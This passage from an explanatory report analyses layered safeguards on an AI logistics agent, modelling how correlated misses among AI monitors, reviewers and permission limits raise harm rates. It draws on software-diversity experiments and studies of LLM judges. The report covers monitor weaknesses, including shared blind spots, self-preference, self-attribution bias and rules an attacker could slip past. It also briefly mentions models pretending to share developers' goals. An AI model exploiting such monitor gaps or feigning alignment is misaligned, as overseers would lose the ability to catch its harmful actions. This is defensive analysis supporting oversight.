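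The directive requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. People who authorize or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement. An off switch limits harm only if someone learns of the problem in time to use it, so the status feedback is as important as the switch. None of these requirements sets a maximum failure rate, so a planner can't infer ε or m3 from a system's compliance.

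The wording may have changed since. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the most recent. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Defense Department on June 5 to update the directive within 90 days (by about September 3) and to review it every year after that. An operator should check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 text.

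It is less clear whether the policy should cover software like the logistics agent. The 2023 directive covers weapon systems, and an agent that only moves fuel and spare parts is hard to describe as one. CSIS favors a wider definition that would treat the kill chain itself, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions within the existing framework and says people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous weapons systems" and "agentic warfare". If an agent can release munitions to a unit in the field, the choice of definition could determine whether the directive applies to it.

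## How correlated misses raise the joint miss rate

As the earlier example showed, the number of harmful actions that take effect can triple when the reviewer is fooled by many of the same actions as the monitor. Even layers that different people built from different parts can miss the same actions, because some harmful actions are hard for anyone to recognize.

### The two-layer identity

The miss correlation, φ (phi), measures how much two layers tend to miss the same harmful actions. It is the ordinary correlation between the two layers' scores, where a layer's score for each harmful action is 1 if it misses the action and 0 if it catches it. Zero means the misses are uncorrelated, and a positive value means they tend to coincide.

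The covariance of the two sets of scores is the joint miss rate minus m1 × m2, and the standard deviation of a layer's scores is √(m(1 − m)). Since a correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations,

J12 = m1 × m2 + φ × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

where J12 is the share of harmful actions that both layers miss. The first term is the multiplication rule and the second is the error in it. The equation is exact for any two layers, because it only rearranges the definition of φ.

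For the monitor and the reviewer, the square root is √(0.09 × 0.16) = 0.12. With φ = 0.3, the joint rate is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.056, nearly three times the product. Yang found a median φ of at least 0.34 between pairs of AI judges, so 0.3 is not extreme. The table assumes that the permission limit misses a tenth of what gets past both other layers.

| φ | Share that monitor and reviewer both miss | Harmful actions that take effect a year |
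|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.056 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 8.0 |
| 0.67 | 0.100 | 10.0 |

The table stops at 0.67 because two layers can't both miss more actions than the better one misses alone. The monitor misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful actions and the reviewer misses 200, so at least 100 of the reviewer's misses are actions that the monitor caught. For layers with unequal miss rates, Yang gives the highest possible correlation as

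φmax = √(m1(1 − m2) / (m2(1 − m1)))

where m1 is the smaller rate. Here that is √(0.08 / 0.18), or 0.67. Only layers with equal miss rates can reach φ = 1.

A small φ can therefore accompany a large overlap, which an operator could easily overlook by reading φ without its maximum. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, φ between the paid testers' misses and the classifier's was 0.09, but it could not have exceeded 0.14 because the two miss rates were so unequal. Both missed 110 commands, about 60 percent of the way from the 100 expected under independence to the maximum of 116.

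The same φ also matters more when the layers have low miss rates. If two layers each miss 10 percent and φ = 0.1, they jointly miss 1.9 percent, about twice the product of their miss rates. If they each miss 1 percent, they jointly miss 0.109 percent, about eleven times the product. As an operator improves the layers, the multiplication rule underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor unless the correlation also falls.

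With three layers, knowing φ for every pair does not determine the joint miss rate. Suppose all three pairs in the logistics example have φ = 0. The monitor and the permission limit then miss the same 10 harmful actions a year. The reviewer could catch all 10 or miss all 10 and still have zero correlation with each of the other layers, depending on which other harmful actions the reviewer misses. Anywhere from 0 to 10 harmful actions a year could therefore take effect.

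### Why separately built layers miss the same actions

Much of the theory comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. Its proponents hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the versions would tend to fail together even if the teams had no contact.

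Their argument depends on how much the difficulty of the inputs varies. Applied to layers, case difficulty, θ (theta), is the chance that a layer of a given kind misses a particular harmful action. If two teams build such layers separately, both layers miss that action with probability θ². Averaging over all harmful actions gives

J12 = average of θ² = m² + variance of θ

where m is the average of θ, which is also each layer's solo miss rate. The variance is zero only if every harmful action is equally hard, and otherwise it is positive. The joint rate therefore exceeds the product whenever difficulty varies.

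Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time under one set of conditions and 60 percent under another. If someone picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. Neither coin affects the other, but they match slightly more often because both face the same conditions.

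The difference is small for the coins because the two conditions are similar, but it can be very large for safety layers. Suppose 900 of the logistics agent's 1,000 harmful actions are easy to catch, and each layer misses 1 percent of them. The other 100 are hard to catch, and each layer misses 91 percent of those. Each layer then misses 9 easy actions and 91 hard ones, so its solo miss rate is 10 percent.

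| Number of layers | Easy actions that all miss | Hard actions that all miss | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 91 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 82.8 | 8.3% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 75.4 | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | almost none | 38.9 | 3.9% | one in ten billion |

The first layer removes nearly all the easy actions, so 91 of the 100 that reach the second layer are hard. The second layer is as good as the first, but it misses 83 percent of what it receives. An operator who looked only at those results might think the second layer was faulty and replace it with another of the same kind, which would do no better. The correlation between the two layers' misses is 0.81, although the teams that built them shared nothing.

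Mild variation raises the joint miss rate much less. If two layers each missed 5 percent of one half of the harmful actions and 15 percent of the other half, their joint miss rate would be 1.25 percent, close to the 1 percent that multiplication gives. Most of the increase comes from a small group of actions that nearly every layer misses. The earlier split by kind of misbehavior had the same effect, because all three layers were weak against concealed harm.

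Better layers can still miss the same cases. Eckhardt and Lee stress that the variance of difficulty across inputs, rather than the average difficulty, measures the departure from independence. In their hypothetical example, programs fail on an average of only 2 in 10,000 inputs, but mostly on the same few. A majority vote among five such programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, but the reduction would be more than a hundred thousandfold if failures were independent. Reaching one failure in a billion would take 17 programs instead of the five needed under independence. A majority vote differs from layers that can each stop an action, but in both, assuming independence underestimates the failure rate when the components share hard cases.

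Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that these results are averages over the versions that teams might have written. The failures of a particular pair may overlap more or less than average. The formula is also hard to use for prediction, because estimating the difficulty of a single case would require testing many separately built versions on it. In their view, multiplying two versions' failure rates does not give the failure rate of the pair, which has to be measured directly. The same should hold for a monitor and a reviewer.

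### Layers that find different actions hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both layers find the same actions hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption and let teams use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If θ1 and θ2 are the difficulties of an action for the two kinds of layer, the joint miss rate becomes

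J12 = m1 × m2 + covariance of θ1 and θ2

The covariance between two layers' misses can be negative. If one layer tends to catch the actions that the other tends to miss, the pair misses fewer actions than the multiplication rule predicts.

Suppose half of the logistics agent's harmful actions are mistakes buried in long orders, and the other half are short orders with misleading explanations. The monitor doesn't tire on long orders, so it misses only 2 percent of the buried mistakes, but it misses 18 percent of the actions with misleading explanations. The reviewer knows the depots, so she misses only 4 percent of the actions with misleading explanations, but she misses 36 percent of the buried mistakes. Their solo miss rates are still 0.1 and 0.2. The joint miss rate is the average of 0.02 × 0.36 and 0.18 × 0.04, which is 0.0072, so about 0.7 harmful actions a year get past all three layers.

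If the reviewer instead shared the monitor's weakness, missing 36 percent of the actions with misleading explanations and 4 percent of the buried mistakes, the joint miss rate would be 0.0328 and 3.3 harmful actions a year would take effect. Each layer's own miss rate on a mixed set of actions is the same in both cases. To distinguish the cases, testers could measure each layer's miss rate separately for each type of action.

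Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. One experiment with errors deliberately planted in programs did find one, but Littlewood and colleagues consider that case contrived. If an operator could establish that the correlation was zero or negative, the product of the two monitors' solo miss rates would be a safe upper estimate of their joint miss rate. Without that evidence, the operator can still reasonably expect two monitors that use different methods to share fewer misses than two that use the same method and have the same solo rates, because different methods are unlikely to produce exactly the same pattern of difficulty.

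A layer that differs from the existing ones can still be a poor choice if it misses too much. Suppose 100 harmful actions get past the first monitor, and the operator can add either a second monitor that catches half of them or an unrelated check that misses 60 percent of all harmful actions. The second monitor would leave 50 for the remaining layers to stop and the unrelated check would leave 60, so the second monitor is the better choice even though its misses overlap with the first's. The value of a new layer depends on its miss rate on the actions that get past the existing layers, which reflects both its overall miss rate and how much its misses overlap with theirs.

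### Shared causes and the floor they set

Layers can also fail together because one event disables them all, however easy the harmful action would have been to catch. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe such failures as multiple failures with a shared cause and warn that they can defeat redundancy. The nuclear industry led work on estimating them, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975. Engineers look for anything that could make components fail together, such as a shared design or maintenance procedure.

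The simplest estimate uses a beta factor, β, the share of a layer's failures that come from causes affecting every layer at once. For k layers that each have a miss rate of m,

J ≈ β × m + ((1 − β) × m)^k

The first term covers misses from shared causes, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. With m = 0.1 and β = 0.1, two layers jointly miss about 1.8 percent of harmful actions and three miss about 1.1 percent. Adding layers shrinks only the second term, so the joint rate never falls below 1 percent. If the layers missed independently, the joint rate would be 0.1 percent for three layers and 0.01 percent for four.

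Under this formula, adding a fourth layer to the three would stop fewer than one more of the 1,000 harmful actions a year, while halving β to 0.05 would stop about five more.

Suppose all three layers on the logistics network rely on one authorization server, and actions go ahead unchecked when it is down. If outages let through 1 percent of harmful actions, 10 a year take effect. With the solo miss rates unchanged, about 1.6 more get through because all three layers miss them separately. The total is 11.6 a year, compared with 2 if the layers' misses were independent. Blocking actions during an outage would prevent the 10, but it would also stop legitimate shipments until the server recovered.

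In the basic model, every shared cause disables all the layers, which overstates the joint miss rate for faults that disable only some of them. The event log, for example, feeds the monitor and the reviewer's screen but not the permission limit. If the log failed to record 1 percent of harmful actions, 10 a year would escape the monitor and the reviewer, and the permission limit would stop 9 of them. More detailed models count causes that disable two layers separately from those that disable three.

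A shared cause has the same mathematical effect as a set of actions with a difficulty of 1, which every layer is certain to miss. In the example with a difficulty of 0.91, each new layer still stopped 9 percent of the hard actions that reached it, so the joint miss rate kept falling slowly. At a difficulty of 1, another layer of the same kind stops none of these actions. If a new layer barely reduces the joint miss rate, the operator needs to determine whether the layers share a dependency that should be repaired, or whether the missed actions are hard for all of them to detect and require a layer that works differently.

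### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The classic test of independence, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, also used a military task. Students at two US universities worked separately from the same specification to write part of an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

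Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst passed more than 99 percent of the tests. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

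One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed all of those tests and 613 others. If the two had failed independently, their failure rates would predict 0.3 joint failures. If the Irvine program had been a safety layer, adding the Virginia program behind it would have reduced misses from 936 to 323. That is a threefold improvement, while multiplying the miss rates would have predicted an improvement of about three thousandfold. The correlation between the two programs' failures is 0.59, the maximum possible given their unequal failure rates.

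Knight and Leveson traced some of the joint failures to the same subtle mistake in different programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer after rounding. Others overlooked one of the two ways that three points can form a straight line. These errors fit the idea that some parts of a task are harder than others. Knight and Leveson also suggest that ordinary testing may contribute to joint failures by removing the unusual mistakes and leaving the common ones. If so, tuning each safety layer until it passes the standard tests could reduce its solo miss rate while making the layers' remaining misses more alike.

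The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. Redundancy can still help. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than the best individual programs.

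In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different coding tools and each failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

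Most of the faults involved two of the specification's 15 launch conditions. Both conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that encloses them. The experiment doesn't show whether this step is hard for anyone or whether the models learned the same wrong shortcut from similar training data.

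Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That improvement looks large partly because one very poor program accounts for more than half of the individual failures, and two better programs can outvote it. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each on average and never more than 419, so nearly all of them failed on about the same number of tests. Voting removed the isolated faults but had almost no effect on the shared one.

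The experiments tested programs that calculate an answer, which differ from layers that judge another system's actions, so neither experiment gives a value of φ for the logistics network. But they show that having different authors, and even different programming languages, is weak evidence of independence.

### Two physically different sensors

Missile warning systems use a stronger form of diversity. US satellites detect the infrared radiation from a rocket's exhaust, and large radars in the United States, Canada and Britain track objects from the ground. Together they can identify the type of missile and its direction, according to The Star's *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). US Strategic Command uses evidence from both kinds of sensor to judge the threat from a possible launch, according to Hayes (2026) in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile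 Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. The military calls this dual phenomenology, meaning that the two sensors detect different physical effects of the same event. The instruction dates from 2011, and Hayes notes that a newer one may have replaced it, but he thinks the basic design still applies.

Using both sensors helps because their errors have different sources. An infrared satellite may register sun glare as a launch, but the glare shouldn't produce a radar track of a missile. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, an event that is hard to interpret with one sensor may be easy to interpret with the other.

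Requiring both sensors to agree is an all-must-flag arrangement, used mainly to reduce false alarms. If each sensor wrongly reported a launch in 1 percent of ambiguous events, both would do so in 1 in 10,000 if their errors were uncorrelated, or about 1 in 900 with a correlation of 0.1. But a real launch would go unconfirmed if either sensor missed it. That trade makes sense where a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and Hayes quotes the instruction as allowing "little room for error" in strategic warning. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in the field, the same instruction allows more false alarms in exchange for speed, because there is no time to wait for certainty before those missiles arrive.

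The two sensors are still not completely separate, because their data pass through common centers that compare the reports and send warnings to commanders. The system protects these messages by sending them along both a fast peacetime route and a slower route meant to survive an attack. Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different physical principles reduces shared failures in the sensors but doesn't rule out shared design faults in the software that processes their data.

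A logistics operator could apply this idea by weighing trucks at the depot gate. The monitor and the reviewer both read records that the agent can alter, but a false delivery record doesn't change a truck's weight. If a wrong weight were enough to hold a truck, the scale would catch some harmful actions that both the monitor and the reviewer missed. It would miss a correct load sent to the wrong unit, so its solo miss rate might be high even though its misses were only weakly correlated with those of the monitor and the reviewer.

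### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask a similar question about the techniques developers use to make AI systems safe in the first place. They checked seven techniques against seven conditions that could cause a technique to fail. Three need few resources and fit easily into current training methods. The first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people prefer. The second is a variant in which another AI gives the feedback, guided by written principles. The third, weak-to-strong generalization, trains a capable model under the supervision of a weaker one.

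Dung and Mai conclude that these three techniques share almost all their failure modes. Each could fail if AI capabilities advanced too far or too suddenly, or if a model learned early in training to pretend that it shared its developers' goals. Each could also fail to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. All three depend on outputs being easier to judge than to produce, and on good behavior in training carrying over to new situations. This overlap is unsurprising because all three use feedback to adjust the same kind of pretrained model.

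Other combinations look more promising in theory. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a system that was hiding its goals. Representation engineering finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai find only one failure mode that clearly affects both, dangerous generalization from training, so they recommend research on combining them, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. They also argue that a technique that fails more often may deserve priority over a more reliable one if its failures overlap less with those of existing techniques. This follows from the chain rule, unless the new technique fails so often that its independence adds little protection.

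Dung and Mai's analysis gives no correlations. A shared failure mode is a condition that has a non-negligible chance of defeating both techniques, but the condition may never arise, and one technique may still work if it does. Two techniques that share only one failure mode could therefore have a higher φ than two that share five, if that one accounted for most of their failures. Dung and Mai describe their judgments as exploratory and their list of conditions as incomplete.

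They also leave monitoring out of the comparison. Training techniques mainly affect the misbehavior rate p, whereas the monitor, the reviewer and the permission limit determine the joint miss rate. The two rates could be linked if a developer trained the agent and its monitor with the same techniques. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the training generalizes badly. If it generalizes well, the agent's misbehavior rate is 0.0005 and the monitor's miss rate is 0.05. If it generalizes badly, the rates are 0.0055 and 0.55. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.1, as in the baseline, and the other two layers are unchanged. But the expected number of harmful actions that take effect rises from 2 a year to 6.5. That average combines about 60 a year if the training generalizes badly with 0.5 a year if it generalizes well.

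## AI monitors built on the same or similar models

An operator may buy the agent, its monitor and a backup monitor from one developer. Models that share a base model, training data or developer have a shared lineage, which can raise the residual rate in two ways. First, similar monitors may miss the same actions, which would put their joint miss rate well above the product of their individual miss rates. Second, a monitor similar to the agent may miss more of that agent's harmful actions than its test results suggest, even if it is the only monitor. The measured value of m1 is then too low, and correcting for overlap between layers will not fix it.

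### Two AI judges compared with fixed rules

Yang measured the overlap between five checks on 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked. Four of the checks were AI judges, language models that read a proposed action and return a verdict, as an AI monitor does. Three of the judges were Claude models and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The fifth check was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns without using a model.

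Claude Opus and Claude Haiku each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, about 1.1 percent of the actions would have gotten past both models, but 29 did, or 5.2 percent. The fixed rules missed 13.4 percent, but only 7 actions (1.3 percent) got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, Haiku also missed about half, and the rules missed about an eighth.

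Yang converts these results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. The formula is

n = ln(J) / ln(g)

where J is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the solo miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). For Opus and Haiku, g is 0.105, so n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. The two judges together were worth 1.3 independent layers. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119), or about 2.1.

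The minimum value of n is 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. If one layer misses 10 percent and another misses 50 percent, n is at least 1.54, even when the weaker layer misses everything the better one does. Yang therefore reports each pair's minimum beside its score. For the pairs discussed here, the minimum is between 1.0 and 1.2.

Pairing judges from different vendors helped little more than pairing judges from the same vendor. When Yang counted an escalation to a human as a miss, pairs of Claude judges were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers. Yang also paired a DeepSeek judge with each of the other four judges, and those pairs were worth 1.26 to 1.34. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude model did slightly better, at 1.34 to 1.44, but the GPT-5.5 verdicts were collected earlier, with no record of the model version or settings, so Yang doesn't attribute the difference to the vendor.

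The table applies these ranges to the logistics network under two assumptions. The first is that the existing monitor and the added check each have a 10 percent miss rate, which makes their joint miss rate 0.1 to the power n. The second is that the reviewer and the permission limit miss independently.

| Check added behind the monitor | Equivalent layers, n | Joint miss rate of the pair | Harmful actions that take effect a year |
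|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Judge from the same vendor | 1.22–1.32 | 4.8–6.0% | 1.0–1.2 |
| Judge from a different vendor (DeepSeek pairs) | 1.26–1.34 | 4.6–5.5% | 0.9–1.1 |
| Fixed rules | 1.86–2.09 | 0.8–1.4% | 0.2–0.3 |
| Fully independent check | 2 | 1% | 0.2 |

A second judge still roughly halves the harm, which may be enough to justify adding it. An operator who multiplied the miss rates would expect a 90 percent reduction.

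Monitors can rank differently depending on whether escalating an action to a human counts as catching it. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 actions instead of blocking them. Its miss rate is 1.4 percent if escalations count as catches and 9.8 percent if they don't. The stricter count suits the logistics network better because the reviewer there already sees every action.

Solo miss rates were a poor guide to what a layer would add. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted the actions that all three missed but a further check caught. Over the four groups, the fixed rules caught 86 such actions and a fourth judge caught 22, although their solo miss rates were almost the same (13.9 and 13.3 percent on the stricter count). An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rules' solo miss rate to 11.1 percent, but it caught none of the actions that a group of three judges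 had missed.

### How far the result extends

Shared lineage may not be the main reason the judges overlapped. Eckhardt and Lee showed that variation in case difficulty alone can make unrelated layers miss the same actions. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 percent of the judges' excess overlap, depending on how the calculation scored difficulty and counted escalations. Yang concludes that the share can't be determined from the data, and that the remaining overlap doesn't prove the models have a common flaw. Difficulty may also explain why changing vendors helped so little, since a hard case can be hard for any language model.

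The result for the rules is also less certain than it looks in the table. Yang found no detectable correlation between the rules and the judges, but a planned statistical test did not establish that they were independent, mostly because there were too few joint misses for a precise answer. The examples were written for testing, and no attacker adapted to the checks. Someone who knows a set of text patterns can look for an action that matches none of them, so the overlap might not stay low under a deliberate attack.

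The rules also had some advantages in the test. Yang helped to create them, and their developers had tuned them on one of the three sets of examples and patched them after failures on another. On the third set, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for, they missed 52.9 percent. If a rule layer with that miss rate backed up the logistics monitor, about 1.1 harmful actions a year would take effect even if the two layers' misses were independent, no fewer than with a second judge. On a set of risky commands from another research team, where every check missed most cases, the misses of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

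A permission limit restricts what the agent can reach, whereas Yang's rules search the text of its actions. The limit seems likely to overlap with an AI monitor no more than the rules do, but Yang's study included neither permission limits nor human reviewers.

During the study, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field recording which model had responded. An operator who pays for two different models as monitors could likewise be running the same one twice for a time. Logging which model answers each call would reveal this.

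### Panels of judges on other tasks

Researchers who use groups of AI judges to grade text have found similar overlap. They often express it as an effective number of votes,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. For a stack in which any layer can stop an action, those 51 matter more than the 2.18, because adding judges from the same panel could not have caught them.

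*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed (the random starting point of a training run) did not remove the shared errors, although on one dataset errors overlapped noticeably more among models from the same family.

The best evidence for changing vendors comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops. *SynthAVE* compared 21 judge configurations and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If those correlations carried over to two monitors that each miss 10 percent, the joint miss rate would be 5.8 percent for monitors from one family and 4.1 percent for monitors from two. That reduction of about 30 percent would be worth having at a similar price, but the joint rate would still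 be four times the 1 percent expected if the monitors' misses were independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation between vendors' models. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This is partly because the measure subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast, so two models that answered 50 percent to every question would have a correlation of 1. Spiro also compared the models with human forecasters. On questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared, people's average errors on five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the models'. That correlation disappeared on later questions, and five topics are too few to establish much. But if models pick up people's blind spots from human writing, a human reviewer may be less independent of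 an AI monitor than the operator assumes.

### Whether stronger models fail more alike

Two monitors that are both usually right will often agree for that reason alone, so raw agreement exaggerates how similar they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

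Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree no more than that, and 1 is the maximum. CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains the trend. If the trend continues, an operator who upgrades both monitors could lower each monitor's miss rate but make their misses more correlated.

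Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. On that second set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs from the same developer and about 8 points higher for pairs with the same architecture.

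Accuracy could matter more than whether two models share a developer. On the first set of questions, a shared developer raised agreement by only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. Kim and colleagues also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. They know of no public link between the two. Buyers can't always tell from product names whether two models are related.

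These agreement rates can't be used in the formula for joint misses. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong. A monitor that can only call an action harmful or harmless has just one way to miss, so two monitors that miss the same action always agree. The operator needs to know how often both monitors are wrong, which Kim and colleagues' 60 percent figure doesn't measure.

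A newer study of AI-written programs complicates the trend. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and ran the programs on the same tests. About two-thirds of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and the overlap grew on unusual inputs. But the stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models.

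The two findings may be compatible. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, while Nogueira and colleagues also compared strong models with weak ones. Strong models avoid the simple errors that weak models share, which makes them less like the weak models but not less like each other. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly, and the strongest models wrote none. The studies also used different tasks and measures, and neither included the strongest models of late 2026, so an operator can't tell from them whether a monitor upgrade will raise or lower the correlation.

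Nogueira and colleagues also compared the gain from a majority vote among programs with the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of five programs achieved 44 percent of that possible gain when they came from different models and 24 percent when they came from one model. Even the most reliable pair of models (97 percent) was less reliable than the better model in that pair alone (98 percent). In a majority vote, poor programs can outvote a good one. This can't happen on the logistics network, where any layer can stop an action, so a weak second monitor is less of a danger there, though it would still add false alarms.

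### A monitor that resembles the agent

The monitor's miss rate has to describe the actions of the agent it will watch. Testers often measure it on examples from other sources, and a monitor that shares the agent's lineage may do worse on the agent's own actions. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio to check for this in software development, where one model may write code that a related model reviews:

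ratio = miss rate on the builder's own flaws / miss rate on flaws from other sources

A ratio of 1 means the resemblance makes no difference. If the logistics monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions from other sources and the ratio is 2, its true m1 is 0.2, and four harmful actions a year take effect instead of two. The multiplication rule still works if the operator enters 0.2 for m1. Ghanem's article is conceptual and gives no measured ratio for an agent and its monitor.

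Goel and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the ratio can exceed 1. They had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Adjusting for the accuracy of the models being marked lowered the correlations for individual judges to between 0.35 and 0.65.

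Kim and colleagues describe a simple way for this to happen. A judge that would itself give a wrong answer marks that answer correct whenever another model gives it. In the logistics example, a monitor that misreads a depot code in the same way as the agent will approve the misrouted fuel, even if it doesn't recognize or favor the agent.

### How much self-preference is a measurement artifact

Several earlier studies reported that AI judges prefer their own answers even when those answers are worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of this effect comes from how researchers measured it. A judge's own answer is usually wrong on questions it finds hard, and it may be unable to tell good answers to those questions from bad ones, in which case it will choose its own fairly often by chance.

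Roytburg and colleagues separated the explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose that answer just as often, its choice did not depend on authorship. They applied this control to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

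The remaining tenth was unevenly spread. On a set of math problems, a small Llama model chose its own wrong answers 33 percent of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers slightly more often, so it showed no self-preference. A large Qwen model still favored its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points on a general knowledge test. Larger models tended to show more of the remaining effect. All the models were fairly old, and they compared answers rather than looking for dangerous actions.

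For the logistics operator, this changes the remedy more than the miss rate. A monitor that approves a harmful action because it can't assess the action has still missed it. But hiding which model produced the action would help only if the monitor has a real preference for that model's work. A monitor that lacks the necessary knowledge needs better information or a more capable replacement. The same caution applies to the favoritism that Goel and colleagues found, because they adjusted for the accuracy of the models being graded but not for whether the judge could have answered each question itself.

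### When a model checks its own work

How an operator presents an action to the monitor can also affect the verdict. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the same actions in different positions in a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as material from the user. In the other versions, the model rated the action either in the response that produced it or in answer to a follow-up question. Because the action stayed the same, the difficulty of judging it can't explain a change in the rating, so the objection from Roytburg and colleagues doesn't apply.

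In one experiment, models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated whether each fix was correct, which the researchers then checked by running tests. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in a follow-up, and 0.89 when it did so in the response that produced the fix. Wrongly ordered pairs therefore rose from about 1 in 100 to as many as 11 in 100. The inflated ratings went mainly to faulty fixes, which a monitor is meant to catch.

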